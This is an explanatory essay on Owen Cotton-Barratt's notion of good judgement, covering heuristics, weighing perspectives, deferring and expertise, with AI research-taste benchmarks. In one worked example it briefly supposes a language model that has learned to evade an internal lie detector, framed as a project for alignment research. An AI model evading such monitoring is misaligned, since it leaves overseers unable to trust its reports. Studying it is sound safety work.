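# Owen Cotton-Barratt's account of good judgement and its components

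## What Cotton-Barratt means by good judgement

Good judgement is the ability to make sound decisions, especially where rules and data do not determine the answer. The phrase has no agreed technical meaning. In *"Good judgement" and its components*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2020) described it as "mental processes which tend to lead to good decisions". He divided it into an understanding of the world and heuristics, or rules of thumb, and added the skill of deciding how much weight to give each source of advice. He wrote the essay for people involved in effective altruism, many of whom considered good judgement a key trait for their community but had no shared definition of it.

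Effective altruism is both a research field and a practical movement, whose members look for the best ways to do good and try to put them into practice. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, their projects range from malaria nets to research on the future of AI. Many members accept longtermism, which is roughly the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) stress that effects thousands or even millions of years away may bear on what people should do now. In *'Longtermism'*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) reserves the name "strong longtermism" for the bolder claim that improving the long-run future is *the* key moral priority of our time.

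Cotton-Barratt came to these questions from mathematics, in which he holds an Oxford doctorate. The effective altruism website's profile, *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, also lists him as a former Director of Research at the Centre for Effective Altruism. When the essay appeared, he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he ran a two-year programme for junior researchers. Answering readers' questions online nine days later, in *AMA*, Cotton-Barratt (2020) said that much of his research was about how people can make good decisions under deep uncertainty. He also said that effective altruism needed people who are decent at working out what to do among innumerable possibilities more than it needed researchers as such, and that research was only one use for such people. He is now a research consultant, according to Forethought's *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, and writes with its researchers about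 AI tools that might help people reason and coordinate.

### How the essay came about

Cotton-Barratt wrote the notes to answer a question from Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers tackling large global problems. He was not thinking of publishing them until Todd suggested it. He tidied them up, checked quickly that they did not seem harmful, and posted them on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, on 19 August 2020. On 24 August he also posted *"Good judgement" and its components* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and rationality. There he called it a "personal ontology", meaning a set of categories he had found useful in his own thinking, and said he expected most of the claims to be fairly uncontroversial. In September, 80,000 Hours published Todd's own article, *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it*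 (2020), which uses a somewhat narrower notion of good judgement.

Cotton-Barratt offers no data for his categories and cites no literature. He also asserts that good decision-making is centrally important for longtermists in effective altruism, but explicitly sets aside his reasons. His later post *Everyday longtermism* gives some of them. It argues that the long term matters, but that most of it is too far off for anyone to see clearly what to do about it. People can, however, act now to help future decision-makers be well placed, care about the right things and choose well. In the discussion below the post, he added that this argument assumes only that an action's indirect effects, fifty or more years on, matter more in expectation than its directly observable effects, not that the future will be astronomically large.

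To one reader of that post, narrower goals, such as abolishing factory farming, seemed more robust because they are less likely to lead people to pursue a false proxy. For instance, voters who look for good character may pick politicians who seem reliable over those with the best policies, and people who learn a few decision-making skills may become overconfident. Cotton-Barratt himself guessed that this kind of everyday longtermism has very limited leverage on anything in the next decade or two. For urgent problems, then, the case for good judgement has to depend on the decisions of the people who work on them directly.

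### The definition

Cotton-Barratt defines judgement by how a person arrives at a decision. He brings in results only with the words "tend to", so a process counts if it usually leads to good decisions across the situations in which someone relies on it, even if it sometimes fails. Because the process ends in a decision, judgement involves more than forming accurate beliefs. He leaves open what makes a decision good. It could be that things turn out well, or that the choice was the best one available given what the person could have known at the time.

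He gives no test cases, but his wording is enough to settle some. One is a gambler who stakes a year's savings on a single number at roulette and wins. A European wheel has 37 numbers and a winning one pays 35 to 1, so the bet loses about 2.7% of the stake on average, and habitually betting one's savings this way tends to ruin people. Even if the win makes this decision a good one, the process behind it usually produces losses, so the gambler has no claim to good judgement.

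The same feature makes good judgement hard to detect from outside. Suppose one adviser's method gives the right answer 70% of the time and another's 50% of the time. Over ten decisions, the second adviser will get seven or more right about 17% of the time, and the first will get five or fewer right about 15% of the time. Few people make even ten large decisions of the same kind whose results anyone can check, so a reputation for good judgement may depend a fair amount on luck.

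A harder case is a skilled planner with harmful aims, such as a fraudster who reads people well, prepares for every contingency and has stayed out of prison for thirty years. A commenter on LessWrong asked Cotton-Barratt whether good judgement and good decision-making are identical. The commenter thought they might differ, because someone who makes good decisions makes choices that they themselves will like, whereas someone with good judgement is likely to bring about results that the person praising them will like too. Cotton-Barratt agreed that there was a useful distinction, but he regards judgement and decision-making as pretty much the same thing and thinks the difference lies in how one assesses "good". He had mostly meant something like "globally good", which includes the alignment of values that the commenter described, but he said there is also a "prudential" sense that leaves it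 out. The fraudster has good judgement in the prudential sense but not in the sense that Cotton-Barratt mainly intended.

This answer fits a little awkwardly with the rest of his account, because neither an understanding of the world nor a stock of heuristics obviously includes caring about the right things. It is therefore unclear which component the fraudster is missing. Values fit most plausibly under heuristics, since heuristics state which properties make a decision good, and Cotton-Barratt's own examples include "don't lie" and "avoid doing sketchy things". However, he does not classify values this way himself. The global sense also means that people who disagree about values will disagree about who has good judgement, even if they agree on every fact about how the person thinks.

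The choice of sense also matters in practice. In a comment on the EA Forum version, a user called MichaelA pointed out that good judgement could in some cases serve counterproductive goals, a worry that arises only for the prudential sense. Cotton-Barratt shares the worry in his later post, where he separates being strategic from being virtuous. Strategic people move into areas where their actions have larger effects, so a person who becomes more strategic without becoming more virtuous may do more harm. He would rather people became virtuous first, and he recommends commonsense morality, such as not misleading people and being reliable, as a backstop. In that post he uses "good decisions" to mean both aiming for good things and doing a good job of it.

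A person can resolve, for good reasons, to sleep before answering an angry email, and still answer it at midnight. The LessWrong commenter wanted to count self-control as a further capability, distinct from understanding the world. Cotton-Barratt put it under meta-level judgement, his name for judging how much weight to give each perspective on a decision. When an abstract sense of what would be good conflicts with a short-term drive, a heuristic determines which one the person follows. On this view, the emailer followed the wrong one, so the lapse was a fault of judgement. But Cotton-Barratt also granted that a separate term would help, and suggested describing self-control as a strategy for "acting according to one's better judgement". On that description, the emailer's judgement was fine and the failure came afterwards. The two replies explain the lapse differently, and his definition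 is compatible with either, depending on whether "decision" means what the person concluded or what the person did.

### Intelligence, rationality and an earlier definition

In April 2021 Ozzie Gooen, another EA Forum user, asked Cotton-Barratt how much of good judgement general intelligence explains. Gooen guessed that the two correlate heavily, and had the impression that people with good judgement closely match the people hedge funds want as analysts. Cotton-Barratt's quick guess was that general intelligence is very helpful, as it is for many complex skills, but that someone can have a great deal of it without having very good judgement. He thought this was partly because people have not necessarily had good feedback to learn from. In August 2020 a commenter called MaxRa had observed that people seem to develop good judgement on their own where they get feedback and have something at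 stake, such as when deciding how to get a tasty meal or whom to talk to about a personal problem. Nobody offered data to support these impressions. If Cotton-Barratt's explanation is right, intelligence and judgement should correlate more closely in fields where results come back quickly than in long-range strategy.

Clever people can also go wrong for reasons that have little to do with missing knowledge. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024), Cotton-Barratt described wisdom as something like thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. His example of someone smart but unwise is a person who makes a plan in which each clever step follows well from the one before, but who loses sight of the plan's purpose and ends up working against the original goal. Wisdom in this sense is narrower than good judgement, since a person could avoid every large error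 and still make many mediocre decisions.

Gordon Worley asked Cotton-Barratt whether "good judgement" was a rebranding of LessWrong-style rationality for effective altruists. Cotton-Barratt replied that he had not consciously thought about branding, and agreed that the two ideas cover similar territory. But he said "rationality" refers both to the goal of thinking well and to a culture with its own body of writing, and he wanted a name for the goal that didn't take much of a stance on what people should read to achieve it. He said that plenty of people who have never heard of either community have many elements of good judgement, and he wanted to be able to point to what they do well. Worley also saw a use for the neutral wording, because some effective altruists dislike LessWrong enough to reject even its sound ideas.

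Others in effective altruism had tried to define the phrase, and MichaelA (2022) later gathered several attempts in *Collection of definitions of "good judgement"*. In the earliest, *Thoughts on doing good through non-standard EA career pathways*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2019) writes that people with good judgement are good at spotting the important questions, making quick guesses, seeing where evidence misleads, sensing how the world works and which plans are likely to succeed, and knowing when they are out of their depth and whom to trust. Much of this fits under Cotton-Barratt's headings, but he has no separate heading for choosing questions.

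Cotton-Barratt says good judgement has two ingredients, understanding of the world and heuristics. He then describes meta-level judgement as one important kind of judgement. It involves weighing the perspectives relevant to a decision, which can range from a rule such as "don't lie" to a spreadsheet or a marketer's advice. MichaelA attributes three ingredients to Cotton-Barratt, but counting two fits Cotton-Barratt's view that people almost always use heuristics to choose those weights too.

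## Understanding and heuristics, and how each is built

In Cotton-Barratt's account, understanding of the world lets a person predict how things are now, where they are heading and what different actions would change. It requires knowledge of the relevant facts and skills such as building models and making calibrated estimates. Estimates are calibrated if stated confidence matches how often they are right, so claims made with 80% confidence are true about four times in five. Someone can understand one field well and another badly, but he thinks some of these skills carry over between fields. For example, an epidemiologist who moves into economics may keep the habit of asking what a model leaves out but has to learn the facts of the new field.

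Heuristics, in Cotton-Barratt's account, are rules of thumb for what makes a decision good, without a full causal explanation of why. Some apply to almost any decision, such as "avoid doing sketchy things", while others apply to only one kind, such as putting a lot of weight on coding tests when hiring programmers. A manager who understands hiring might know how well test results predict later work, and for which jobs they predict it poorly. A manager who has only the heuristic looks at the test results first, and will often hire the same person.

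In Cotton-Barratt's account, both understanding and heuristics can be explicit or implicit, though he thinks people hold most heuristics implicitly. In his example of a firm deciding whether to publish a slightly inaccurate advert, a gut prediction of what will happen counts as a model of the world just as a spreadsheet does, while "don't lie" is a heuristic that anyone can state. The distinction affects how to test an experienced colleague's bad feeling about a plan. If the feeling is a prediction that the plan will fail, events can prove it wrong, but if it comes from a rule, the only way to tell whether to trust it is to look at how well the rule has worked over many decisions.

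Cotton-Barratt argues that good judgement generally needs both understanding and heuristics. People who have only heuristics find it hard to think through situations unlike those they have faced before. But people can calculate consequences only to a limited extent, and some knowledge is easier to keep as a rule. Someone tempted to lie could estimate each time who might find out and how much trust they would lose, but this would take effort, and the temptation would probably bias the estimates.

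Experienced firefighters combine heuristics and understanding. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that Klein's team found commanders of firefighting companies usually considered a single option, which came to mind because the fire resembled earlier ones. The commander then imagined carrying it out, changed it if he foresaw a problem, and moved to another option only if no change would fix it. Recognition serves roughly as a heuristic here, and imagining the outcome uses understanding. Recognition is less help in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpected damage to their heat shielding, which is the paper's example of a fire that commanders have had no chance to learn from. A commander who knows how hot steel behaves could still reason from that knowledge.

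### Building understanding

Cotton-Barratt advises people to improve their understanding by learning the foundational facts of important fields and practising model-building and forecasting. He doesn't describe a routine for this, but Neel Nanda offers one from his work on the inner workings of neural networks in *How I Think About My Research Process*, a 2025 series of posts. Nanda recommends writing down a prediction and the reasons for it before pursuing an idea, then going back afterwards to see what one missed. The reasons are worth recording because a prediction can come true by luck even if the model behind it is wrong.

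People can also borrow models from others, which is quicker but leaves them unsure how far to trust those models. Cotton-Barratt points out that even a model someone doesn't trust can be useful, because it can suggest where to look. If a colleague claims that the supply of chips will determine how fast AI improves, a listener who doubts this can still look up the supply of chips and form their own view of how much it matters.

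The commenter MaxRa wondered whether an adversary could exploit this by steering people away from what is important, and recalled doing so in a board game by offering an opponent "helpful" clues, but thought it was probably an edge case. People can also miss what is important without an adversary, since a model built in good faith can omit a major factor and give its users no reason to look for it. Comparing models from people who disagree offers some protection, at least where their omissions differ.

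### Building heuristics

People start to form heuristics by noticing what worked and what did not. A researcher whose last two projects stalled for lack of data might form the rule "get the data before designing the study". Cotton-Barratt would have the researcher treat this as a hypothesis to test, because two bad experiences could easily have another cause.

People also learn heuristics from one another, which can be much more efficient. Cotton-Barratt thinks writing is a poor way to pass them on, because where a rule applies and how much weight it deserves are subtle questions. This is one reason he recommends spending time with people who have good judgement and watching how they decide. He suggests asking them about decisions that seemed surprising or didn't quite make sense, and getting their feedback on one's own if they know enough of the context.

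Work with nurses in neonatal intensive care provides some evidence that asking people about particular decisions can uncover their tacit rules. According to Kahneman and Klein, these nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not describe how. Researchers then asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, the researchers wrote a training programme for new staff. So instruction can pass on at least some tacit rules once someone has drawn them out.

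Researchers often call this kind of skill research taste. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah (2021) defines it roughly as the ability to choose good problems, while Nanda includes every ambiguous decision in a project, such as which odd result to pursue. Olah suggests listing research ideas, asking a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discussing the disagreements. Nanda suggests predicting a mentor's answer before asking for it. If the prediction is wrong, the student finds out which fact or rule the mentor used, then summarizes the reasoning until the mentor agrees with the summary.

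Some experienced researchers distrust this advice. Olah quotes Christian Szegedy, who said that most of his research errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms, and that people initially dismissed most of his best work. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, because researchers who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be around to give advice.

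As an example of how the methods fit together, suppose an alignment researcher, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, is choosing between two projects for the next six months. The first would apply a published lie detector, which reads a model's internal activity, to a newer model. The second would test whether the detector still works on a model that has learned to evade it. The researcher gives the first project an 80% chance of a usable result and the second 30%, but thinks the second result would be worth four times as much. If the first result is worth 1, the second project has the higher expected value, 1.2 against 0.8, and this holds as long as its chance of success is above 20%.

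The researcher expects the mentor to prefer the safer project, but the mentor picks the riskier one. The mentor explains that two similar extensions went out of date when the next model appeared, which led to a rule against work that a new release will soon overtake. The researcher asks when the rule doesn't apply. The mentor would ignore it if someone needed the result this month, or if a student had never finished a project. A written version of the rule might well have left out both exceptions. The mentor also knows that the researcher has never trained a model of this size, and thinks 30% is too high.

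They settle on a two-week trial with a small model. If the results bring the estimate below 20%, the researcher will take the safer project. The researcher also writes down the mentor's rule as a hypothesis and plans to check a year later whether a new release overtook the work on the lie detector. If another group carries out the rejected project, the researcher can get feedback from its results without doing the work, which is another of Olah's exercises.

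### Rules that nobody can explain

A commenter called ofer thought that people usually need a good understanding of why a heuristic works and what following it leads to. People never see what would have happened if they had not followed it, and its indirect effects may outweigh the ones they notice.

Cotton-Barratt agreed that understanding why a heuristic is good can increase trust in it. He also said that looking for an explanation and finding none is evidence against a heuristic, especially if people can't see even a plausible mechanism. But he rejected understanding as a general requirement for trust, because most heuristics work on a tiny scale and people hold far too many of them, mostly implicitly, to understand each one. Even with explicit rules, he thought people can be justified in trusting a rule before they fully understand it. He knows only part of why it is good to avoid sketchy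 things, and would have wanted his past self to give that rule some weight before thinking about the reasons at all.

A failed search for a mechanism can be strong evidence against one rule and almost no evidence against another. Suppose a careful search finds a plausible mechanism for 80% of sound rules and 30% of unsound ones, since people can invent a mechanism for almost anything. If the search fails, someone who was 50% confident in the rule should drop to 22%, while someone who was 90% confident should drop only to 72%. For a tiny rule, such as when to pause in a conversation, a search might succeed for only 10% of sound rules and 5% of unsound ones. If that search fails, someone who was 50% confident should drop only to about 49%.

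Ofer replied that the original point concerned explicit heuristics, and that some implicit ones may be products of evolution that serve people well even if nobody can see why. This resolved much of the disagreement. Cotton-Barratt doubted that the line between implicit and explicit is always clear, but agreed that anyone who adopts an explicit rule from someone else should usually understand why it works, unless the rule comes from a trusted source. People can also treat a new rule as a hypothesis and see how it performs before giving it any weight.

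Kahneman and Klein supply evidence for both sides. The nurses used reliable cues for years without being able to state them. But an early twentieth-century physician, who often had intuitions about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid, tested them by feeling the patients' tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself. His experience repeatedly seemed to confirm his skill, and only an understanding of how typhoid spreads could have corrected him. His case supports ofer's worry about unseen alternatives, which Cotton-Barratt's reply does not fully answer.

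### When experience teaches sound rules

Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment has to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and people need enough practice to learn them, with quick and unambiguous feedback. An environment that involves chance can still meet these conditions. In poker, for example, good players reliably find favourable bets even though they lose many hands. Confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds, because people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy.

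Professionals can also overestimate how far their skill extends. Financial analysts may be good at judging whether a company will do well, but Kahneman and Klein say this skill does not extend to judging whether its shares are underpriced. They think expertise is usually uneven in this way, which fits Cotton-Barratt's remark that understanding varies a lot by domain.

One review found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. The result for personnel selectors matters for the rule about coding tests, since experience evidently does not make people good at choosing staff by impression. Fixed formulas tend to do better than people where cues are weak. In 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, formulas beat human judges in 63, roughly tied with them in 65 and lost in 8.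 Much of the advantage comes from consistency, because people given the same facts twice often reach different conclusions. An employer who always gives the test the same weight gains some of that consistency, even if no one can explain the weight.

Long-term strategy meets the conditions worst. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' long-range political forecasts and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible because large historical developments are too complex. The experts' failure doesn't prove that, but it does show that experience had not helped them. This is awkward for Cotton-Barratt, who singles out strategic questions as particularly tricky and important.

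Choosing research projects is only somewhat easier to learn. Olah notes that testing an idea often takes months, so researchers get feedback on their taste only a few times a year. Suppose a researcher finishes three projects a year for ten years, half of them chosen using a rule that raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. Even with an effect that large, there is about an 18% chance that the projects chosen using the rule will do no better than the others. Nanda expects people to learn to design experiments much faster than they learn to choose problems, because feedback on experiments can arrive within hours or days.

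Researchers can now score the choice of experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight AI research problems in which a human or an AI model proposes one experiment after another while a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and took the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Scoring was precise and typically took under ten minutes, so the tasks come close to the conditions that Kahneman and Klein describe.

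The experts behind the strongest human attempts also used a heuristic. They first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, and later disregarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. It is easy to see why this rule works, and a few hours of computing are enough to learn how large an improvement must be to be meaningful. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check a result.

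The scores are less informative about research without a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four problems were too few for the drop to be statistically significant. They also did not test how well models choose problems to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to judge pairs of AI safety research proposals, and had to use experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. They estimate that human researchers agree with the key 77% of the time, even after discussing disagreements and keeping only the confident answers. The best model, Fable 5, reached 60%. A high score on this test means agreeing with experts, who could share the same mistaken taste.

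### How copied rules go stale

Copying heuristics from others is faster than learning them from one's own results, but it becomes riskier as more people do it. Cotton-Barratt worries that if nobody has to ground a heuristic in their own experience, or in cases they have heard about directly, it can keep spreading after circumstances have changed and it is no longer useful.

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers built a simple model of this problem. He imagined a species in which some individuals spend effort learning from the environment and others copy a member of the previous generation. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy learners, and so get recent information with little effort. If everyone copies, nobody is monitoring the environment, and the information eventually becomes useless. Copying therefore spreads only until copiers do no better than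 learners. At that point the population as a whole does no better than if nobody had copied.

Suppose a right rule earns 10 points, a wrong one earns nothing, and learning the right rule for oneself takes away 3 points. Learners then get 7. Copying spreads until copied rules are right only 70% of the time, at which point copiers also average 7. *Model 18*, an online tutorial that rebuilds Rogers's model, gives a formula for the share of copiers at that point. The share is about 74% if circumstances change in one generation out of ten and make every old rule wrong. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* adds age groups to the model and gets the same result, so copiers do no better than learners even when they can learn from elders.

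Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, replied that individuals can combine the two methods by copying first, then learning for themselves if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. In the example, someone who does this gets 10 in the 70% of cases where the copied rule is right. In the other 30%, they notice the failure without penalty, learn the right rule and get 7, for an average of 9.1. If everyone adopts the habit, copied rules fail only when circumstances have just changed, and the average rises to 9.7. Enquist and colleagues found that the strategy typically beats pure individual learning but can lose its advantage if copying is very inaccurate or burdensome, or if the environment changes very often.

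Rogers modelled genes and culture in an imaginary species, so the lesson for researchers' rules of thumb is only an analogy. The lesson also depends heavily on people noticing when a copied rule fails. If people notice only half of the bad rules they copy, their average in the example falls from 9.1 to about 8, and if they notice none it falls back to 7. Copying first and testing later should therefore work well for rules about running experiments and much less well for rules about long-term strategy, where a bad rule can go unnoticed for years.

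Even the coding-test rule could become outdated in this way. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, an AI agent wrote the code for the human experts as well as for the models, and a laboratory that works like this needs less of the skill that a coding test measures directly. The test may still identify able people, but evidence from when programmers wrote all the code themselves can't show whether it does, and an employer who never hires low scorers won't find out either.

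## Weighing perspectives and deciding when to rely on others

Someone who suspects that a rule of thumb is out of date still has to decide how far to follow it. This takes meta-level judgement, which is the weighing of perspectives. Object-level judgement is about a subject itself, such as AI or how to run an organisation.

In Cotton-Barratt's example, a firm is deciding whether to publish a slightly inaccurate advert. The firm expects the advert to make a good impression and bring in users, and could avoid the inaccuracy only with much more awkward wording. The decision-maker has six perspectives to consider, and Cotton-Barratt thinks each has something legitimate to contribute. He doesn't score them, so the scores below, which run from -10 (do not publish) to +10 (publish), are invented for illustration.

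| Perspective | Illustrative score |
|---|---|
| The heuristic "don't lie" | -9 |
| The heuristic "have snappy adverts" | +6 |
| A gut prediction of what will happen | +3 |
| A spreadsheet model of what will happen | +4 |
| A partner's advice | -4 |
| A professional marketer's advice | +5 |

With equal weights, the average is +0.83, which narrowly favours publishing. Doubling the weight on "don't lie" lowers it to -0.57. The answer changes once honesty counts for about 1.6 times as much as each of the other perspectives, so people only need to decide whether honesty deserves that much extra weight, without working out an exact figure.

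Some perspectives may also come from the same source. If the snappiness rule originally came from marketers, it and the marketer's advice are arguably one voice at +5.5, and the average of the five remaining voices is -0.1. But perhaps the partner was only repeating "don't lie". If those two also count as one voice, at -6.5, the average rises to +1.5. Correcting only the double counting one notices can therefore shift a decision in the wrong direction.

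Cotton-Barratt also allows one perspective to dominate. Someone who treats "don't lie" as a veto will not publish, whatever the other scores, whereas someone who counts honesty double would publish if the spreadsheet's score rose from +4 to +10. A veto is quick to apply and hard to talk oneself out of, but it rules out a rounding error in an advert as firmly as it rules out fraud.

### Why the weights rest on heuristics

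Understanding can inform the weights, since marketers ought to know about adverts, and so can experience of a partner who always seems to give good advice. Even so, Cotton-Barratt thinks people almost always choose the weights by heuristic, and usually without stating them. He gives his reason in a single sentence, which expands into this argument:

1. To reach a decision, a person has to combine perspectives that disagree, usually by weighting them.
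2. The person could build a model of how far to trust each perspective.
3. Building the model involves further choices, such as whether it is worth the time and how far to trust the result.
4. Another model could settle those choices, but it would raise the same questions about itself.
5. People have limited time and ability to think, so they cannot go on building models forever.
6. At some point, therefore, they have to rely on a heuristic.

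The argument shows that some step in every decision goes unmodelled, which is much weaker than showing that most weights are heuristic. A firm that had a marketer's predictions for 200 past adverts, and the results of each, could calculate how much weight to give the predictions and use a rule of thumb only to decide when it had enough data. The unmodelled step need not be a heuristic in Cotton-Barratt's sense, because people sometimes stop thinking when a deadline arrives or they get tired, without applying any rule about what makes a decision good. His "almost always" is a claim about how people behave. It is plausible, because few people keep records like that firm's, but he supports it only with his own impression.

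The regress also applies only to one decision at a time. A firm that finds its long deliberations lead to no better decisions than its short ones can change its rule for when to stop deliberating. This fits Cotton-Barratt's view that understanding and heuristics can improve each other.

MichaelA counts meta-level judgement as a third ingredient of good judgement, and warns that the summaries in the collection might misrepresent people's views. In Cotton-Barratt's scheme, judgement consists of understanding and heuristics, and "object-level" and "meta-level" describe what the judgement is about. Knowing that marketers have seen many campaigns is understanding, and trusting a partner in tricky situations is a heuristic, so weighing advice doesn't seem to need a third ingredient. MichaelA's version may still be the better list of things to practise, since someone can know a subject well and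 be bad at choosing whom to listen to.

Cotton-Barratt values meta-level judgement as a "force-multiplier" on the best object-level judgement available to decision-makers. If one adviser is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, a decision-maker who picks one at random will be right 70% of the time. Following the majority raises this to about 79% if the advisers err independently, and knowing which adviser is best raises it to 90%. But if all three are right 60% of the time, no adviser is a better choice than the others.

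He also expects good meta-level judgement to make badly damaging mistakes much less likely. He doesn't explain why, but people who listen to several perspectives have more chances to hear from someone who has spotted the danger.

### When to defer

People often let someone else's view replace their own. In *Deferring* (2022), Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two reasons for doing so. Epistemic deferring means giving someone else's view more weight than one's own because they are better placed to know, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. Deferring to authority means going along with a view because of a formal or social expectation, which people can do without changing their own opinion. For example, someone helping a friend cook may cut the carrots the friend's way despite preferring another.

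Cotton-Barratt's case for epistemic deferring starts from the claim that, for most questions, people can identify someone who would judge better than they would, given the same facts. Deferring is then correct to the extent that people want accuracy above all else and will make the effort to find the better judgement. A visitor who asks where to get good coffee easily meets both conditions. A student who wants to become a good forecaster doesn't meet the first, because the student mainly wants to learn, and copying an expert's accurate forecasts would teach them little.

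When the conditions for deferring are only partly met, as is often the case, he suggests deferring partly. In his example, someone prefers job X, but friends and family overwhelmingly favour job Y. Their opinion might settle a close call but would not overturn a clear preference. This doesn't quite fit his definition of deferring, because their view gets less weight than the person's own.

Deferring can fail even when people choose the right person to defer to. In Cotton-Barratt's example, Aditi would make a better decision than Sarah. Sarah may still do worse by deferring if she cannot explain enough of the situation to Aditi, or if the right decision has too many details for Aditi to pass on. In the extreme case, Sarah reads an article and guesses from it what Aditi would say. A three-hour conversation, in which Sarah could question Aditi's reasons and suggest changes to the plan, would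 be much safer.

Deferring can also slow learning, because people who act on their own models find out sooner where those models are wrong. It can muddle beliefs too, because people forget why they believe something and so don't notice when they know enough to stop deferring. For example, an employee may adopt the boss's plan as a working assumption and gradually come to believe it.

Long chains of deferral make it hard to tell how many people reached a view independently. One commenter described a conversation in which Jemima makes an odd claim, Mark defers to her, and Mary defers to both. Bill hears three people agree, although only Jemima had any evidence. If her evidence justifies multiplying the odds by three, Bill should move from 50% to 75%, but he will reach 96% if he counts it three times. Cotton-Barratt found this worrying, but thought muddled beliefs did more damage overall. He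 is more comfortable when a whole community defers to one known source, such as an expert report, because everyone can see what is happening.

Cotton-Barratt recommends epistemic deferring early in learning a subject with roughly agreed measures of progress, such as a branch of chemistry or riding a unicycle. He advises learners to assume that what they hear is correct while staying intensely curious about why. He also recommends deferring when a good answer is worth the effort of finding out whom to trust, particularly if the person does not want to master the topic or would learn little from deciding alone. People who intend to defer only a little can do so more freely, and they can always ask for advice without deferring.

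Cotton-Barratt's advice to beginners explicitly excludes cause prioritisation, which means comparing which global problems most deserve work. It has no agreed measures of progress, and he says he is more confused about what to recommend there, beyond hearing existing ideas. Longtermist researchers get results so slowly that they would lose little learning by deferring, which is one of his reasons for deferring. But the lack of results also makes it hard to tell who has better judgement, however much effort they make. They can still defer on narrower questions with good evidence, such as how many chips a factory produces, and examine the arguments for other people's priorities instead of deferring to them.

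Deferring to authority drew the most criticism. One reader found the post "tone-deaf, indeed chilling" when effective altruism had a lot of new money and its central organisations were promoting longtermism. Cotton-Barratt replied that he wanted to prevent that kind of obedience by separating the two reasons for deferring, and that he would probably like to see slightly less deferring overall. He worries that leaders who are unwilling to ask people who disagree with a plan to follow it anyway will instead press them to share the beliefs behind it. He would rather an employee told the boss that they were doing as asked but thought another option looked better. Readers suggested calling this "delegating choices", a name he partly liked.

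### How much weight one's own view deserves

Gregory Lewis went much further in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argued that people should give their own conviction no more weight than the conviction of any equally good judge, and should give experts more. In his example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure, although they have the same information and are equally reliable. An outsider who knew only this would settle on 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same, since they are equally likely to have made the mistake.

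Averaging works less well when people have different evidence. Emrik, a commenter on *Deferring*, gave a case equivalent to this one. One person puts the odds of a claim at 2 to 1 in favour, and a colleague puts them at 1 to 2. The average of their probabilities is 50%. But if the colleague started at 1 to 6, the colleague's evidence has tripled the odds. If that evidence is new to the first person, they should triple their own odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%. Lewis acknowledges that simple averaging fails in some cases and treats it as an approximation.

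Deference can also improve each person's guess while making the group's worse. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated people guessing a cow's weight in turn, each combining their own observation with the average of the guesses so far. The more they relied on that average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. If observations are unbiased and independent, and everyone after the first person counts their own observation and the average equally, the hundredth person's typical error is about half what it would be without deference. But the average of all 100 guesses is only as accurate as the average of about 42 independent ones.

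Lewis suggests keeping two figures. Adam can tell others that the tree looks 80% likely to be an oak to him, while acting on the 60% he believes after taking Beatrice's view into account. Emrik suggests that people choose between the figures according to their role. Decision-makers should use all the evidence they can get, including other people's opinions. Experts should protect their independent impressions, because others rely on them, and explorers can pursue neglected ideas even if this makes them less accurate on average. Many researchers fill all three roles, so they would have to make clear which figure they are giving.

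It can also be hard to tell who the experts are. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s wondering whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Choosing between them requires some understanding of the subject. When experts disagree and nobody can tell which side is more reliable, Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer. A longtermist researcher who follows this advice still has to choose something to work on.

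In *Minimal-trust investigations* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offers a way to find people worth trusting. He estimates that 99% of his beliefs rest on some form of trust, but occasionally he stops trusting others on one question and studies it until he can keep up with experts on that narrow topic.

One such investigation concerned insecticide-treated bednets, which several randomized trials had found to reduce malaria. Karnofsky found that some trials had sent staff to check daily or weekly that people were using the nets, which charities do not do. The latest trial had finished in 2001, so mosquitoes might have become resistant to the insecticide since. Some data that people cited as further evidence were estimates that already assumed the nets worked. He concluded that the case for nets held up fairly well, but says most of GiveWell's similar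 investigations left far more doubt.

The work also helps him judge people. He studies a small part of a subject, looks for people who reason well about it, and trusts them more on the rest. He admits that he may misunderstand the part he has studied, and that some people understand a subject well without knowing that part. The method takes a lot of time, but it is one of the few available in a field without agreed measures of progress, because a researcher can use it to judge how people reason without waiting to see whether their predictions come true.

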